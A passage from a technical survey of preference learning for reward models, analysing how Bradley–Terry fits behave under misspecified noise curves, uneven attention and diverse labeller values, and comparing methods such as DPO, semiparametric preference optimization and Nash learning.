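Most of this fits into a few lines, as in this description with invented numbers: "The teacher compares undiscounted returns of 50-step clips, with rewards between 0 and 1 per step, and draws answers from the BTL model with $\beta = 1$. It never skips a question or declares a tie. The learner asked 1,000 questions, chosen by disagreement within its ensemble. The teacher preferred the lower-return clip in 31% of all questions, and in 2% of those where the returns differed by more than 3 points." A reader can tell from this that nearly a third of the labels were wrong, that almost all the errors concerned close pairs, and that the result provides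 little evidence about learning from a person who sometimes presses the wrong key.

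## Mathematical results when the assumed noise curve is wrong

Suppose every option $i$ has a true score $R_i$ and people's answers depend only on the gap between two scores, so that $P(i \succ j) = F(R_i - R_j)$ for some noise curve $F$. The learner assumes that $F$ is logistic when it isn't. This misspecification is mild, since the learner's other assumptions are correct. Whether it does any harm depends on which pairs people compare and how the learned score is used.

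### What a BTL fit always matches

Let $L(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ be the logistic function. People compare options $i$ and $j$ a total of $n_{ij}$ times and pick $i$ in a fraction $p_{ij}$ of them. The learner looks for scores $s_i$ that minimise the cross-entropy loss. At the minimum, the derivative of the loss with respect to each score is zero. Since the derivative of $\ln L(x)$ is $1 - L(x)$, this gives

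$$
\sum_j n_{ij}\, p_{ij} \;=\; \sum_j n_{ij}\, L(s_i - s_j) \qquad \text{for every option } i .
$$

The left side is the number of comparisons that option $i$ won, and the right side is the number that the fitted scores predict. A BTL fit therefore reproduces every option's total number of wins, whatever process produced the answers, but it may still mispredict the result of any particular pairing.

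If people compare all pairs equally often, an option's wins are proportional to its *average win rate*, the mean probability that it beats the others. (Voting theorists call ranking by this rate the Borda count.) The fitted scores must rank the options in the same order. To see why, we can add half a win to both sides for an imaginary comparison of each option with itself. The right side becomes $\sum_j L(s_i - s_j)$, where the sum now includes all options. This is the same increasing function of $s_i$ for every option, so a higher average win rate means a higher fitted score.

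The true scores follow this order too. Because $F$ never decreases, an option $i$ with $R_i > R_k$ does at least as well as $k$ against every third option. It also beats $k$ more than half the time, so its average win rate is higher. With enough answers and every pair compared equally often, a BTL fit therefore ranks the options correctly even if people make errors at a constant rate or sometimes answer at random. In complete chess tournaments, Zermelo's method likewise ranks the players as counting wins would.

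The proof does not require all pairs of replies to be compared equally often. Suppose a chatbot draws both replies to a prompt independently, with probability $q_i$ of drawing reply $i$. Common replies then appear in more comparisons, but every reply faces the same mix of opponents, so the proof still works if we weight each opponent $j$ by $q_j$. The proof does assume that the learner can give every reply its own score, which a neural network may be unable to do if its features hardly distinguish two replies.

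### Missing comparisons can reverse the ranking

In one example, four options have true scores A = 10, B = 2, D = 1 and C = 0. People choose the better option 90% of the time, however large the gap in scores. They see only three of the six possible pairs (A–C, B–D and D–C), each equally often.

These three pairs form no cycle, so BTL scores can reproduce all three frequencies exactly. Odds of nine to one correspond to a score gap of $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$, so the fit puts A 2.2 above C, D 2.2 above C, and B 2.2 above D. B is then 4.4 above C and outranks A, although A is worth five times as much as B.

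| Option | True score | BTL fit to three pairs | BTL fit to all six pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| B | 2 | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| D | 1 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A and B both won 90% of their comparisons, but A faced only C, and B faced only D, which had beaten C 90% of the time. BTL infers the same gap from every 90% win rate, so it scores B, which is two small steps above C, higher than A, which is one large step above C. The model fits the data perfectly, so the analyst cannot detect the error from the data.

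Also comparing A with B just once for every six comparisons of each other pair would correct the order, putting A narrowly back at the top. When all six pairs are compared equally often, the ranking is correct, as the proof requires.

The learning loop could produce this pattern in practice. If people mostly compare clips from the same stage of training, many small improvements can add up to a larger fitted gap than a single large improvement. This depends on the real noise curve, because under BTL noise people would recognise the large improvement far more easily than the small ones.

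### A correct ranking can still lead to a bad choice

Suppose clips A, B and C have returns of 10, 1 and 0, people compare all three pairs equally often, and the error rate is again 10% for every pair. The clips' average win rates are 90%, 50% and 10%. The BTL fit ranks the clips correctly but spaces them equally, with a gap of about 1.63 between A and B and between B and C.

In the earlier example, an agent using the fitted scores would rate a sure B and an even gamble on A or C as equally good, although B is truly worth 1 and the gamble is worth 5 on average. If the chance of A falls to 49%, the agent strictly prefers the sure B and loses an average of 3.9 points. It should take the gamble whenever the chance of A is above 10%, but does so only above 50%.

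No other learning model could repair this, because answers with a constant error rate reveal only the order of the returns.

Assuming the wrong noise curve distorts the agent's decisions far less when the real curve resembles the logistic one. Suppose the returns are 3, 1 and 0, and people follow the probit model, scaled to match BTL at a gap of 1. The agent should gamble when the chance of A is above 33.3%, and with the BTL fit it gambles above 32.3%. A constant error rate would move that threshold to 50%. With returns of 10, 1 and 0, the same probit chooser would almost never make an error about A, so the BTL fit would exaggerate A's lead and the agent would gamble above about 5% instead of 10%. However, measuring error rates that small would take hundreds of millions of answers.

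Chatbot training also depends on the sizes of the gaps between rewards, even when no reply is a gamble. With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, the best policy multiplies each reply's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reply's reward. If the starting model gives A, B and C equal probability, training on the equally spaced scores makes the log-odds of A over B equal to the log-odds of B over C, whereas training on the true returns would make the first nine times the second.

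### When a small model error means a small reward error

The two failures involve a noise curve very different from the logistic one. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, examine whether a nearly correct human model gives a nearly correct reward. They study learning from demonstrations, where the learner infers the reward by watching a person act. They measure the error in the human model by the *KL divergence* between the person's real action probabilities and the assumed ones, which is zero when the two are identical. They measure the error in the reward by the squared distance between its true and learned parameters.

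One negative result holds for every environment with continuous actions, every assumed model and every dataset. In each case, there is a human policy arbitrarily close to the assumed model under which the recorded actions are the most likely ones, yet the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible.

The proof uses a person whose behavior differs from the assumed model only near the observed action. In Hong and colleagues' example, an action is a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter $\theta$ determines whether the person likes high numbers ($\theta$ near 1) or low ones ($\theta$ near 0). The learner sees a single action, 1, and concludes that $\theta$ is about 1. But $\theta$ could be near 0 if the person also favors a tiny interval around 1, where the probability density is a billion times higher than the model predicts. If the interval is narrow enough,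 its total probability is still close to zero, so the divergence from the assumed model is tiny. Hong and colleagues consider such a case unlikely in practice, because the model's error has to fall exactly where the data happen to lie.

This construction does not work for comparisons. A comparison has only two possible answers, so there is no narrow interval to exploit. A recorded answer can be made much more likely on some pair only if the person's probability of giving it differs noticeably from the assumed probability.

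When people nearly always choose the better option, very small changes in their error rate correspond to large changes in the fitted score, so comparisons can mislead a learner even without an adversary. Suppose two clips are 10 points apart and a person follows BTL with $\beta = 1$, except that they answer at random 1% of the time. They now choose the worse clip in about 0.5% of comparisons, and a learner that assumes plain BTL fits a gap of 5.3. The fitted gap is only a little over half the true one, although the KL divergence between the real and assumed choice probabilities is just 0.019.

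Hong and colleagues' positive result requires *strong log-concavity*. This means that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against the reward parameters, curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount $c > 0$. Roughly, an action that becomes less attractive as a reward rises must not become attractive again as it rises further. They then show that the expected squared reward error is at most $2/c$ times the average divergence:

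$$
\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\!\left[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big)\right],
$$

where $\theta^*$ and $\tilde\theta$ are the true and learned parameters, and $\pi^*$ and $\tilde\pi$ are the person's real policy and the assumed one, both at the true reward. The condition can fail in ordinary settings. In a three-by-three grid that they describe, going up is optimal when the parameter is low or high, but not in between.

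A similar bound holds for comparisons, and the argument is short when there are enough answers. Let $\ell(s)$ be the average BTL loss of a set of scores $s$, and fix one option's score at zero. If the loss curves upwards by at least $c$ in every direction, then moving from the fitted scores $\tilde s$ to the true scores $R$ raises it by at least $\tfrac{c}{2}\|\tilde s - R\|^2$. The rise is at most $D$, the average divergence between the real choice probabilities and those that BTL predicts from the true scores, because no prediction can have a divergence below zero. Therefore $\|\tilde s - R\|^2 \le 2D/c$. Only the learning model has to meet the curvature condition, so the bound also covers people who lapse or err at a constant rate.

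The bound is weak when $c$ is small. For a single pair with gap $x$, the curvature of the BTL loss is $L(x)\,(1 - L(x))$, which is close to zero for large gaps. Suppose people pick the better clip 90% of the time, while BTL predicts 91% from the true scores. If the learner considers gaps of up to 3 points, the bound limits the error in the gap to 0.16 points, and the actual error is 0.12. If it considers gaps of up to 10 points, the bound rises to 5.1 points, which is almost useless. With many options, $c$ also depends on the comparisons, and it is zero if some options have no chain of comparisons connecting them to the rest.

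Hong and colleagues tested this relationship in two kinds of simulated environment. In three small grid worlds, the learner had to infer a goal's value from people who underestimated the risk of slipping or cared too little about later rewards. In a lunar landing game, it had to infer the landing pad's position from pilots who misjudged the engine's power or were still learning to fly. In both, the reward error grew with the divergence without sudden jumps, and usually more slowly than in proportion to it.

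Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing a version of the landing game with a few discrete actions, and trained a program to imitate the pooled recordings. The players tended to crash before moving far enough sideways. They then gradually shifted the learner's human model from near-optimal play towards this imitation, and the reward error fell as the model improved.

These experiments give some support for gradual improvement, but the unknown reward was a single number in every case, which left little room for errors in different parameters to offset each other. The simulated people had wrong beliefs or unfinished training, but their noise curve never changed. The guarantees for particular biases are also much weaker than the simulated results. If a person discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.97 per step and the learner assumes 0.98, with five actions and rewards of up to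 3, Hong and colleagues' formula bounds the divergence by 500. The divergence could not exceed 4.6 if the assumed model gave every action a probability of at least 1%.

### Which errors are harmless

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe exactly which errors in the assumed choice model leave the learned reward good enough, again for demonstrations. Their learner has unlimited data and finds a reward that reproduces the person's behaviour exactly. The assumed probability of an action is proportional to $e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}$, where $Q^*$ is the expected return of taking the action and behaving optimally afterwards. This is Luce's formula applied to all available actions at once.

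If the person has some chance of taking every action, the learned reward provably has the right optimal policies if and only if the best actions are the ones the person takes most often. The exact shape of the noise doesn't matter. A learner that assumes error-free demonstrations has no such guarantee if that assumption is wrong in any way.

The first of these results does not extend to comparisons, as the four-option example shows. People in that example usually chose the better option in every pair they saw, and the fitted model reproduced the choice frequencies exactly, but it still gave the wrong option the highest score. In a demonstration, the person chooses among all the actions at once, so the most frequent action gets the highest score, whereas a set of comparisons may never pair the best two options with each other.

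Skalse and Abate also consider a stronger requirement, that the learned reward rank all policies correctly, not just identify the best one. In their model, the learned reward meets this requirement if and only if the rationality constant is the only mistake. This result does carry over to comparisons that BTL can reproduce exactly. If the fitted scores rank every gamble as the true scores do, they must equal the true scores multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. The real choice probabilities must then follow BTL with some other $\beta$.

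Other noise curves usually produce probabilities that BTL cannot reproduce, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. Demonstrations don't have this problem, because any set of positive action probabilities fits Luce's formula for some reward. A BTL fit to comparisons is a compromise between pairs, but it can happen to be right. For example, if the error rate is constant and the true returns are 2, 1 and 0, the fit correctly spaces the returns equally.

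Requiring a perfect ranking of policies is very strict, since a slightly wrong reward may be harmless. Skalse and Abate's later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), therefore measures how wrong the reward is. The distance it uses is 0 for two rewards that rank all policies alike and 1 for two exact opposites.

With this distance, they find that for any model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward, an arbitrarily small change in a person's action probabilities can lead the learner to a reward almost as wrong as the opposite of the true one. Comparisons have the same weakness. If A is better than B by 0.01 and $\beta = 1$, people pick A 50.25% of the time. A bias of half a percentage point towards B lowers this to 49.75%, so the learner ranks B above A. A wrong noise curve alone can't reverse the ranking of a single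 pair, because people still choose the better option more than half the time.

Skalse and Abate (2024) acknowledge in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the proof relies on rewards very close to zero. They consider such rewards unlikely and suggest excluding them, for instance by setting a minimum size.

The difference in how they measure error also largely explains why Skalse and Abate's conclusions are so much more pessimistic than those of Hong and colleagues. Skalse and Abate object that ordinary distance between rewards is a poor measure of error. A reward and the same reward multiplied by 100 are far apart but rank all policies identically, while 0.01 times a reward and −0.01 times it are close together but rank policies in opposite orders. The mistake about A and B is tiny under Hong and colleagues' measure and as large as possible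 under Skalse and Abate's. Both descriptions are reasonable, because someone who acts on the mistake loses only 0.01 points, but that is all there was to gain.

Skalse and Abate also show that a slightly wrong discount factor can lead to a very wrong reward. Suppose a learner assumes a discount of 0.9. It could add 900 points to the reward for entering a room and subtract 1,000 points from the reward for leaving it on the next step. The changes cancel when discounted to the moment of entry, because $900 - 0.9 \times 1000 = 0$, so the behaviour the learner predicts stays the same. A person with a discount of 0.91 would lose 10 points by entering and leaving, which could outweigh every real reward in the task. The behaviour cannot rule out such additions, however close the two discounts are. A learner that keeps its rewards small would not choose numbers this large, but the guarantee has to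 cover every reward that fits the behaviour.

Whether comparisons solve the problem depends on what people compare. If they judge single actions by their optimal advantage, as Dong and colleagues' simulated teacher does, the additions cancel in the same way and the problem remains. If they judge clips by their partial return, the additions don't cancel. A clip that ends inside the room would gain 900 points, and people's answers would show that they don't value it so highly.

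### Learning a policy without assuming a curve

Developers can also avoid choosing a noise curve by using Kallus's Semiparametric Preference Optimization. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those within a fixed divergence $\kappa$ of a reference model, normally the chatbot before training.

The method starts from a known formula for this policy. When KL divergence measures the distance from the reference model, the best policy is

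$$
\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\tau},
$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is a reply, $r$ is the true reward and $\tau$ is a positive number that depends on the permitted divergence. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$
r(x,y) = \tau\, h(x,y) + \lambda(x), \qquad h(x,y) = \ln\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} .
$$

The term $\lambda(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when people compare two replies to the same prompt. If the real noise curve is $F$, the probability of choosing $y_1$ over $y_0$ is therefore

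$$
F\big(\tau\,[h(x,y_1) - h(x,y_0)]\big) = \Psi\big(h(x,y_1) - h(x,y_0)\big),
$$

where the unknown curve $\Psi$ absorbs the unknown number $\tau$. Everything about the prompt and the replies affects the choice only through one number, the difference in $h$. Economists call this a *single-index model* and call that number the index. If the best policy makes one reply twice as likely as the reference model does and the other half as likely, the index is $\ln 2 - \ln 0.5 = 1.39$. Any other pair with an index of 1.39 must have the same choice probability.

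Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses this relationship with the logistic function as $\Psi$. Kallus leaves $\Psi$ unspecified but assumes that the learner's model can represent the best policy and that one curve applies to every question. If the curve can vary between questions, the learner can infer little more than the sign of each gap.

When the noise curve isn't fixed in advance, the index can be stretched unevenly and the curve bent to compensate, leaving the predictions unchanged. Kallus's identification condition rules this out by requiring that any two indices related by such a stretch differ only by a constant factor. The varied comparisons among three replies that he requires are enough to meet this condition, because gaps add up. If the gap from A to B is $u$ and the gap from B to C is $v$, the gap from A to C is $u+v$, so a stretch $m$ must satisfy $m(u+v) = m(u) + m(v)$.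 The only functions that satisfy this for all gaps and never decrease are straight lines through zero. The constant factor can stay unknown, because the developer can rescale the index after training until the policy's divergence from the reference model equals $\kappa$.

The condition fails in the four-option example because a curve that equals 90% for every positive gap fits the three observed pairs perfectly whether A or B is ranked first. Without a fixed curve, the data don't determine the order of A and B, but the BTL fit gives a definite order that is wrong.

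Kallus develops three ways to train the policy. *Profiled SPO* (PSPO) fits the best non-decreasing curve for each candidate policy and scores the policy by how well the policy and curve together predict the answers. It fits the curve by sorting the comparisons by their index and averaging neighbouring groups of answers wherever the observed frequency falls as the index rises. Kallus proves that the result approaches the best policy as data accumulate, but not how quickly. In practice, the objective is rough and difficult to optimise.

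*Orthogonalized SPO* (OSPO) replaces the step-like curve with a smooth estimate. It predicts each answer from the answers to other questions with a similar index. A small error in the estimated curve then has only a second-order effect on the policy, so if the curve is smooth enough, the learner eventually loses little by not knowing it. The objective stays the same if all indices change sign, which would turn the best policy into the worst, so the developer has to check after training that a higher index goes with more wins.

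*Ranking SPO* (RSPO) needs no estimate of the curve, because it compares questions with each other. Let $s_i$ be the index of the chosen reply over the rejected one in question $i$, which is negative if the model disagrees with the person. DPO trains the model to make each $s_i$ large on its own, while RSPO trains it to make $s_i + s_j$ positive for as many pairs of questions as possible. A disagreement on one question is acceptable if the model agrees with the person by a wider margin on another. This works because, under any symmetric and strictly increasing curve, errors are more common when the gap is small. RSPO does not help with constant errors, which are equally common at all gaps.

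Avoiding the curve estimate can require much more data. In one case with a flexible class of policies, Kallus's error bound shrinks roughly like $n^{-1/4}$ for OSPO and $n^{-1/12}$ for RSPO, where $n$ is the number of answers. Halving the bound would take 16 times as many answers with OSPO and 4,096 times as many with RSPO. These are worst-case bounds, and real performance may be much better. They also don't cover the version of RSPO used in the experiments, which replaces the count of positive sums with a smooth logistic loss to make it possible to train a neural network.

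The experiments test all three methods against DPO with simulated answers from the curve

$$
\Psi(u) = \tfrac12\, L\big(4(u - s)\big) + \tfrac12\, L\big(4(u + s)\big),
$$

where $u$ is the gap and $s$ sets the departure from the logistic shape. When $s = 0$, the curve is logistic. When $s = 1.5$, people choose the better option only 56% of the time at a gap of 1, but 94% of the time at a gap of 2. The same curve would arise if people had a strong bias towards whichever reply came first and the experimenter randomised the order, so it isn't an absurd choice.

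In the smaller experiment, a neural network chose among ten actions after training on 1,000 comparisons, and Kallus repeated the procedure 1,000 times. All methods did well with the logistic curve. As $s$ grew, DPO's reward fell. RSPO still did well when the departure from the logistic curve was small, but its reward fell as the departure grew. OSPO did best throughout, while PSPO's reward was lower but almost unaffected by the change in shape.

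Larger values of $s$ also make the answers noisier, so a fall in reward doesn't by itself show that the wrong curve caused it. Comparing the methods gives better evidence, because they all learned from the same kind of answers and only some got much worse. At $s = 0$, DPO's curve is correct and the theory predicts no advantage for OSPO, so OSPO's lead there must have another cause, such as the small sample or how the methods were optimised.

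The other experiment used Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, and 5,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset for preference training. A gold reward model scored two replies to each prompt, and Kallus drew simulated preferences between them using the same family of curves. With logistic noise, the methods performed similarly. As the curve departed from the logistic shape, DPO again lost reward and the new methods performed better. This time RSPO was the most stable of the three new methods, while PSPO and OSPO gave erratic results, probably because they repeatedly re-estimate the curve during training.

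Kallus ran this experiment only four times and says the results should be read qualitatively. The reversal between RSPO and OSPO also calls for caution, since the method with the better guarantee was harder to train on a language model. A developer who doubts the assumed noise curve but little else might start with RSPO, which in this form needs only a small change to DPO's loss.

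## Mathematical results when noise or values differ across questions and people

When only the noise curve is wrong, a BTL fit still ranks the options correctly if people compare every pair equally often. But the ranking may be wrong if some questions are harder to judge than others, or if people want different things.

### Uneven attention can reverse a ranking

Xing gives an example with three options, A, B and C, whose true values are 2, 1 and 0. People have no bias towards any of them, but the attention multiplier, which scales the value gap before it affects the choice, differs between pairs. One version of the example has these numbers:

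| Pair | True gap | Attention multiplier | Log-odds for the better option | Better option chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| B and C | 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 88% |

This could happen if B and C were two drafts of the same answer, with an obvious mistake in C, while A was written quite differently.

The majority picks the better option in every pair, and A is the best of the three. A wins 60% of its comparisons. B wins 40% against A and 88% against C, or 64% on average. A BTL model fit to equally frequent pairs ranks options by average win rate, so it puts B first, with scores of 1.11 for B, 0.98 for A and 0 for C. These are the scores with unlimited data, so collecting more labels would not correct them.

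Xing explains the error geometrically. When log-odds are small, the logistic curve is almost straight, and the BTL fit is approximately the least-squares problem

$$
\min_{s}\; \sum_{(i,j)} \rho_{ij}\,\big[\ell_{ij} - (s_i - s_j)\big]^2 ,
$$

where $\ell_{ij}$ is the observed log-odds of $i$ over $j$ and $\rho_{ij}$ is the pair's share of all comparisons. The sets of log-odds that some scores can produce form a flat surface within the space of all possible sets. The fit is a *projection*, the point on that surface closest to the observed log-odds. It discards whatever part of the data runs around in cycles.

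In the example, the log-odds for A over B, B over C and C over A are 0.4, 2.0 and −0.4. They add up to 2.0, but BTL requires them to add up to zero. When all pairs are equally frequent, the projection subtracts a third of the total, 0.67, from each. The log-odds for A over B become −0.27, so B moves ahead of A. The exact fit puts B only 0.12 ahead. The two results differ because the projection uses a straight-line approximation, which is rough for log-odds as large as 2.

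The order also depends on how often people compare each pair. If they compared A with B one and a half times as often as either of the other pairs, A would come first. Two developers could therefore hire the same labellers to compare the same three replies and still train their models towards different replies.

A good overall fit does not prevent this problem. Xing shows that the cyclic part raises the average loss by about one eighth of its weighted mean square. If all the log-odds in the example were a quarter as large, B would still rank first, but the increase would be only about 0.0035 per comparison, while guessing at random gives a loss of 0.69.

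### Why choices cannot separate value from attention

Xing proves that the choices don't contain enough information for a learner to estimate the multipliers along with the values. Even if people have no biases, any values in the order A, B, C fit the table perfectly, because each multiplier can be set to the log-odds divided by the gap. For example, values of 100, 1 and 0 fit with multipliers of 0.004, 0.004 and 2.

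If people may also have default leanings, their answers no longer determine even the order of the values. Values of 0, 1 and 2 for A, B and C then fit the answers with every multiplier equal to 1, if people lean towards A over B by 1.4, towards A over C by 2.4 and towards B over C by 3. A larger neural network or a prior belief about the values may favour one of these explanations, but we can't use the labels to test that choice. The probability of each answer depends only on the default leaning plus the multiplier times the difference in values, so asking again only measures that sum more precisely.

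Low attention is expensive even when the learner knows the multiplier and there is no default. Suppose the learner only wants to know which of two options is better, when the gap is $\delta$ in one direction or the other. To keep the chance of a wrong conclusion at or below $\alpha$, Xing shows that it needs at least

$$
n \;\ge\; \frac{2(1-2\alpha)^2}{\beta\delta\,\tanh(\beta\delta/2)}
$$

answers, where $\beta$ is the attention multiplier. Take an honest answer that is 5 points better than a fluent one containing a subtle falsehood, and let $\alpha$ be 5%. With a multiplier of 0.1, the learner needs at least 14 answers. With a multiplier of 0.01, it needs about 1,300. And if people lean towards fluent answers by more than 0.05 in log-odds, the majority in the second case prefers the falsehood, so more answers only make the learner more confident in the wrong conclusion.

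Xing recommends distinguishing real ties from unnoticed differences by using evidence other than the answers, such as response times, and by helping labellers with the comparisons that matter.

### When people want different things

Suppose 70% of people prefer A to B by 1 point and 30% prefer B to A by 5 points. Everyone follows BTL with $\beta = 1$. The pooled probability of choosing A is

$$
0.7 \times 0.731 + 0.3 \times 0.007 = 0.514 .
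$$

A wins 51% of the choices, so a BTL fit scores it slightly higher than B. But B's mean value is higher by $0.3 \times 5 - 0.7 \times 1 = 0.8$ points.

This happens because the logistic curve flattens at large gaps. A gap of 5 moves a person's choice probability 0.49 away from one half, and a gap of 1 moves it 0.23, so a preference five times as strong counts only about twice as much. Even if the minority cared a million times as much, A would still win 51% of the choices.

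Noisier people would give a better result. With $\beta = 0.5$, the same population picks B 54% of the time, because both gaps fall on a straighter part of the curve. If nobody made errors, A would win 70% of the time.

The claim that B is better on average assumes that one person's points are worth the same as another's, which choices can't establish. The minority might prefer B by only 1 point but judge five times as carefully, with $\beta = 5$. Their answers would be the same, but the mean would favour A by 0.4 points. A developer with real labellers has to assume a common scale, though an experimenter who simulates the population can define one.

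Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treat differences between people as a case of *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects the answers but is missing from the learner's input. Their example is a chatbot for college applicants. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. A reward model trained on everyone's choices learns to give higher scores to responses that leave the grant out, which greatly harms the few users who need it.

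The ranking by average win rate that they prove for such data matches the ranking by mean value if people's deviations from the mean are independent and identically distributed across options and meet some mild conditions on shape. Normally distributed disagreement with equal spread would qualify, but the 70–30 population does not because its disagreement is lopsided.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the BTL ranking can be wrong even when the majority prefers the option with the higher mean in every pair. They also prove that no deterministic method can always recover the order of the means from pairwise comparisons, even with unlimited data.

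When individuals answer without error, an option's average win rate is its average percentile in people's rankings, so it depends on which other options are included. Suppose 70% of people rank four replies A, B, X, Y and 30% rank them B, X, Y, A. A beats each of the others 70% of the time. B beats A only 30% of the time but always beats X and Y, so its average is 77% and it ranks first. If people had compared only A and B, A would have ranked first. Including X and Y shows that the minority ranks A last, but B would still come first if the minority had only slight preferences among the four replies.

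Hidden context can also come from the labelling instructions. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a public dataset in which people judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on the harmlessness judgements scored the harmful answer higher for 4% of these prompts, the one trained on the helpfulness judgements for 52%, and the one trained on both for 25%.

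Their remedy is to learn a distribution of scores for each reply and rank replies by a pessimistic value from it, so that disagreement lowers a reply's rank. The more successful version lowered the 25% to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. The method does not recover mean values, and it would penalise a reply that a minority badly needs and the majority mildly dislikes.

### How much average welfare can be lost

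Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study how bad the learned policy can be for the average person. They assume that each person values every reply between 0 and 1 and chooses between replies according to BTL, with the same $\beta$ for everyone. A method's *distortion* is the highest average value any policy could achieve divided by the average value of the policy the method learns, for the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, people get on average half the value they could have.

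Some loss is unavoidable if each person answers only one question. In one example, there are a hundred replies and $\beta = 5$. One special reply is worth 1 to 2.47% of people and nothing to everyone else. Each of the other replies is worth 0.01 to the remaining 97.53% and nothing to the minority. When the special reply is compared with any other, the minority's strong preference balances the majority's weak one, and the choices split 50–50. The other replies also split 50–50 against each other because each person values them equally. The data therefore look the same whichever reply is special, and a method can only guess. The special reply is worth 0.0247 to the average person and each of the others 0.0098, so a guess will usually obtain only about 40% of the highest possible average value.

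Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$
\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}} ,
$$

which is 1.08 for $\beta = 1$ and 2.53 for $\beta = 5$. When $\beta$ is large, this is about $\beta/2$.

They then compare the usual method, which fits a BTL reward and maximises it, with *Nash learning from human feedback*, introduced by Munos and colleagues. Nash learning looks for a von Neumann winner, which no rival beats more than half the time. If there is no limit on how far the policy can move from the starting model, the distortion of the BTL method is at least about $\beta$ and at most of order $\beta^2$, while Nash learning achieves the optimal $\beta/2$.

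The difference grows when there is a limit on how far the policy may move. Nash learning keeps its guarantee, but the distortion of the BTL method can grow exponentially with $\beta$. It can be unbounded even for a fixed $\beta$ if the two replies in a pair are not drawn independently. Direct preference optimization has the same distortion as the BTL method in this analysis.

Noise within individuals also helps here. In the classical theory, where people never err, distortion grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of options, even for rules that randomize their choice. With BTL noise, the distortion of both methods has an upper bound that doesn't depend on the number of options, as long as the policy is unconstrained. A simulated population of error-free teachers with different values is therefore an especially hard test for a learner.

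These are worst cases, with unlimited data for a single prompt, and a typical population may lose much less. An average can also hide poor results for a particular group, and *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) examines distortion by group.

### What comparisons reveal about types of people

If the developer knew each labeller's type, they could fit a separate reward for each type. Finding the types takes several answers from each person, as with Thurstone's split groups of judges.

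Two populations with different values can be indistinguishable when each person answers only one question. In the first population, everyone is indifferent between A, B and C. In the second, half the people value them at 2, 1 and 0, the other half at 0, 1 and 2, and $\beta$ is 2. Every pair splits 50–50 in both populations. The difference appears only when the same person's answers are linked. If each person chooses between A and B, then between B and C, 25% of the indifferent population pick A and then B, compared with 40% of the divided population.

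In their survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) report a result by Qin and colleagues that comparisons of two replies cannot identify annotator types and that rankings of three or more are necessary. This makes sense when each person gives only one answer, since a ranking of three contains three connected comparisons. But it is too strong as a general statement, because several comparisons from one person are also connected. Gölz and colleagues note that a learner could recover one person's values up to a constant from enough repeated BTL answers by that person.

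Collecting several answers from each person helps only if the method uses the fact that they came from the same person. The BTL method and Nash learning both work from pooled counts, and Gölz and colleagues show that the lower limit on distortion still applies to them when each person answers several questions. The inference about types also assumes that a person's answers are independent once their values are given. An indifferent person who makes up a ranking on the spot and sticks to it would look like someone with strong opinions. Even a perfect division into types doesn't settle how to compare one type's points with another's.

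### Cycles and equilibrium methods

If the majorities among three options form a perfectly even cycle, a BTL fit gives all three the same score. An uneven cycle is more troublesome:

| Pair | Winner | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | 90% |
| B and C | B | 60% |
| C and A | C | 70% |

The average win rates are 60% for A, 55% for C and 35% for B. A policy trained on the BTL scores without a penalty always gives A, although people prefer C to A 70% of the time.

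Nash learning treats the table as a game. Two players each choose a policy, and each player's payoff is the probability that people prefer their policy's reply to the other's. At the equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing policy. Here the equilibrium policy gives A 14% of the time, B 29% and C 57%. Against A, it wins with probability $0.14 \times 0.5 + 0.29 \times 0.1 + 0.57 \times 0.7 \approx 0.5$. The result is the same against B and C, so it ties with every rival policy.

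If one option beats every other by a majority, the equilibrium always chooses it. In Xing's example, that option is A, so Nash learning avoids the mistake of the BTL fit. In the 70–30 population, Nash learning chooses A, which has a 51% majority, and ignores the minority's strong preference, as the BTL fit does. It also chooses A in the example with X and Y, where the BTL fit chooses B. If each step in people's rankings is worth 1 point, B has the higher mean in that example, 2.3 points against 2.1. Nash learning therefore doesn't do better in every population, despite its better worst-case guarantee.

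Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, add the usual penalty for leaving the starting model $\pi_0$. Their learner solves

$$
\max_{\pi_1}\min_{\pi_2}\; \mathbb{E}\big[P(y_1 \succ y_2)\big] - \frac{1}{\eta} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_1 \| \pi_0) + \frac{1}{\eta} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_2 \| \pi_0),
$$

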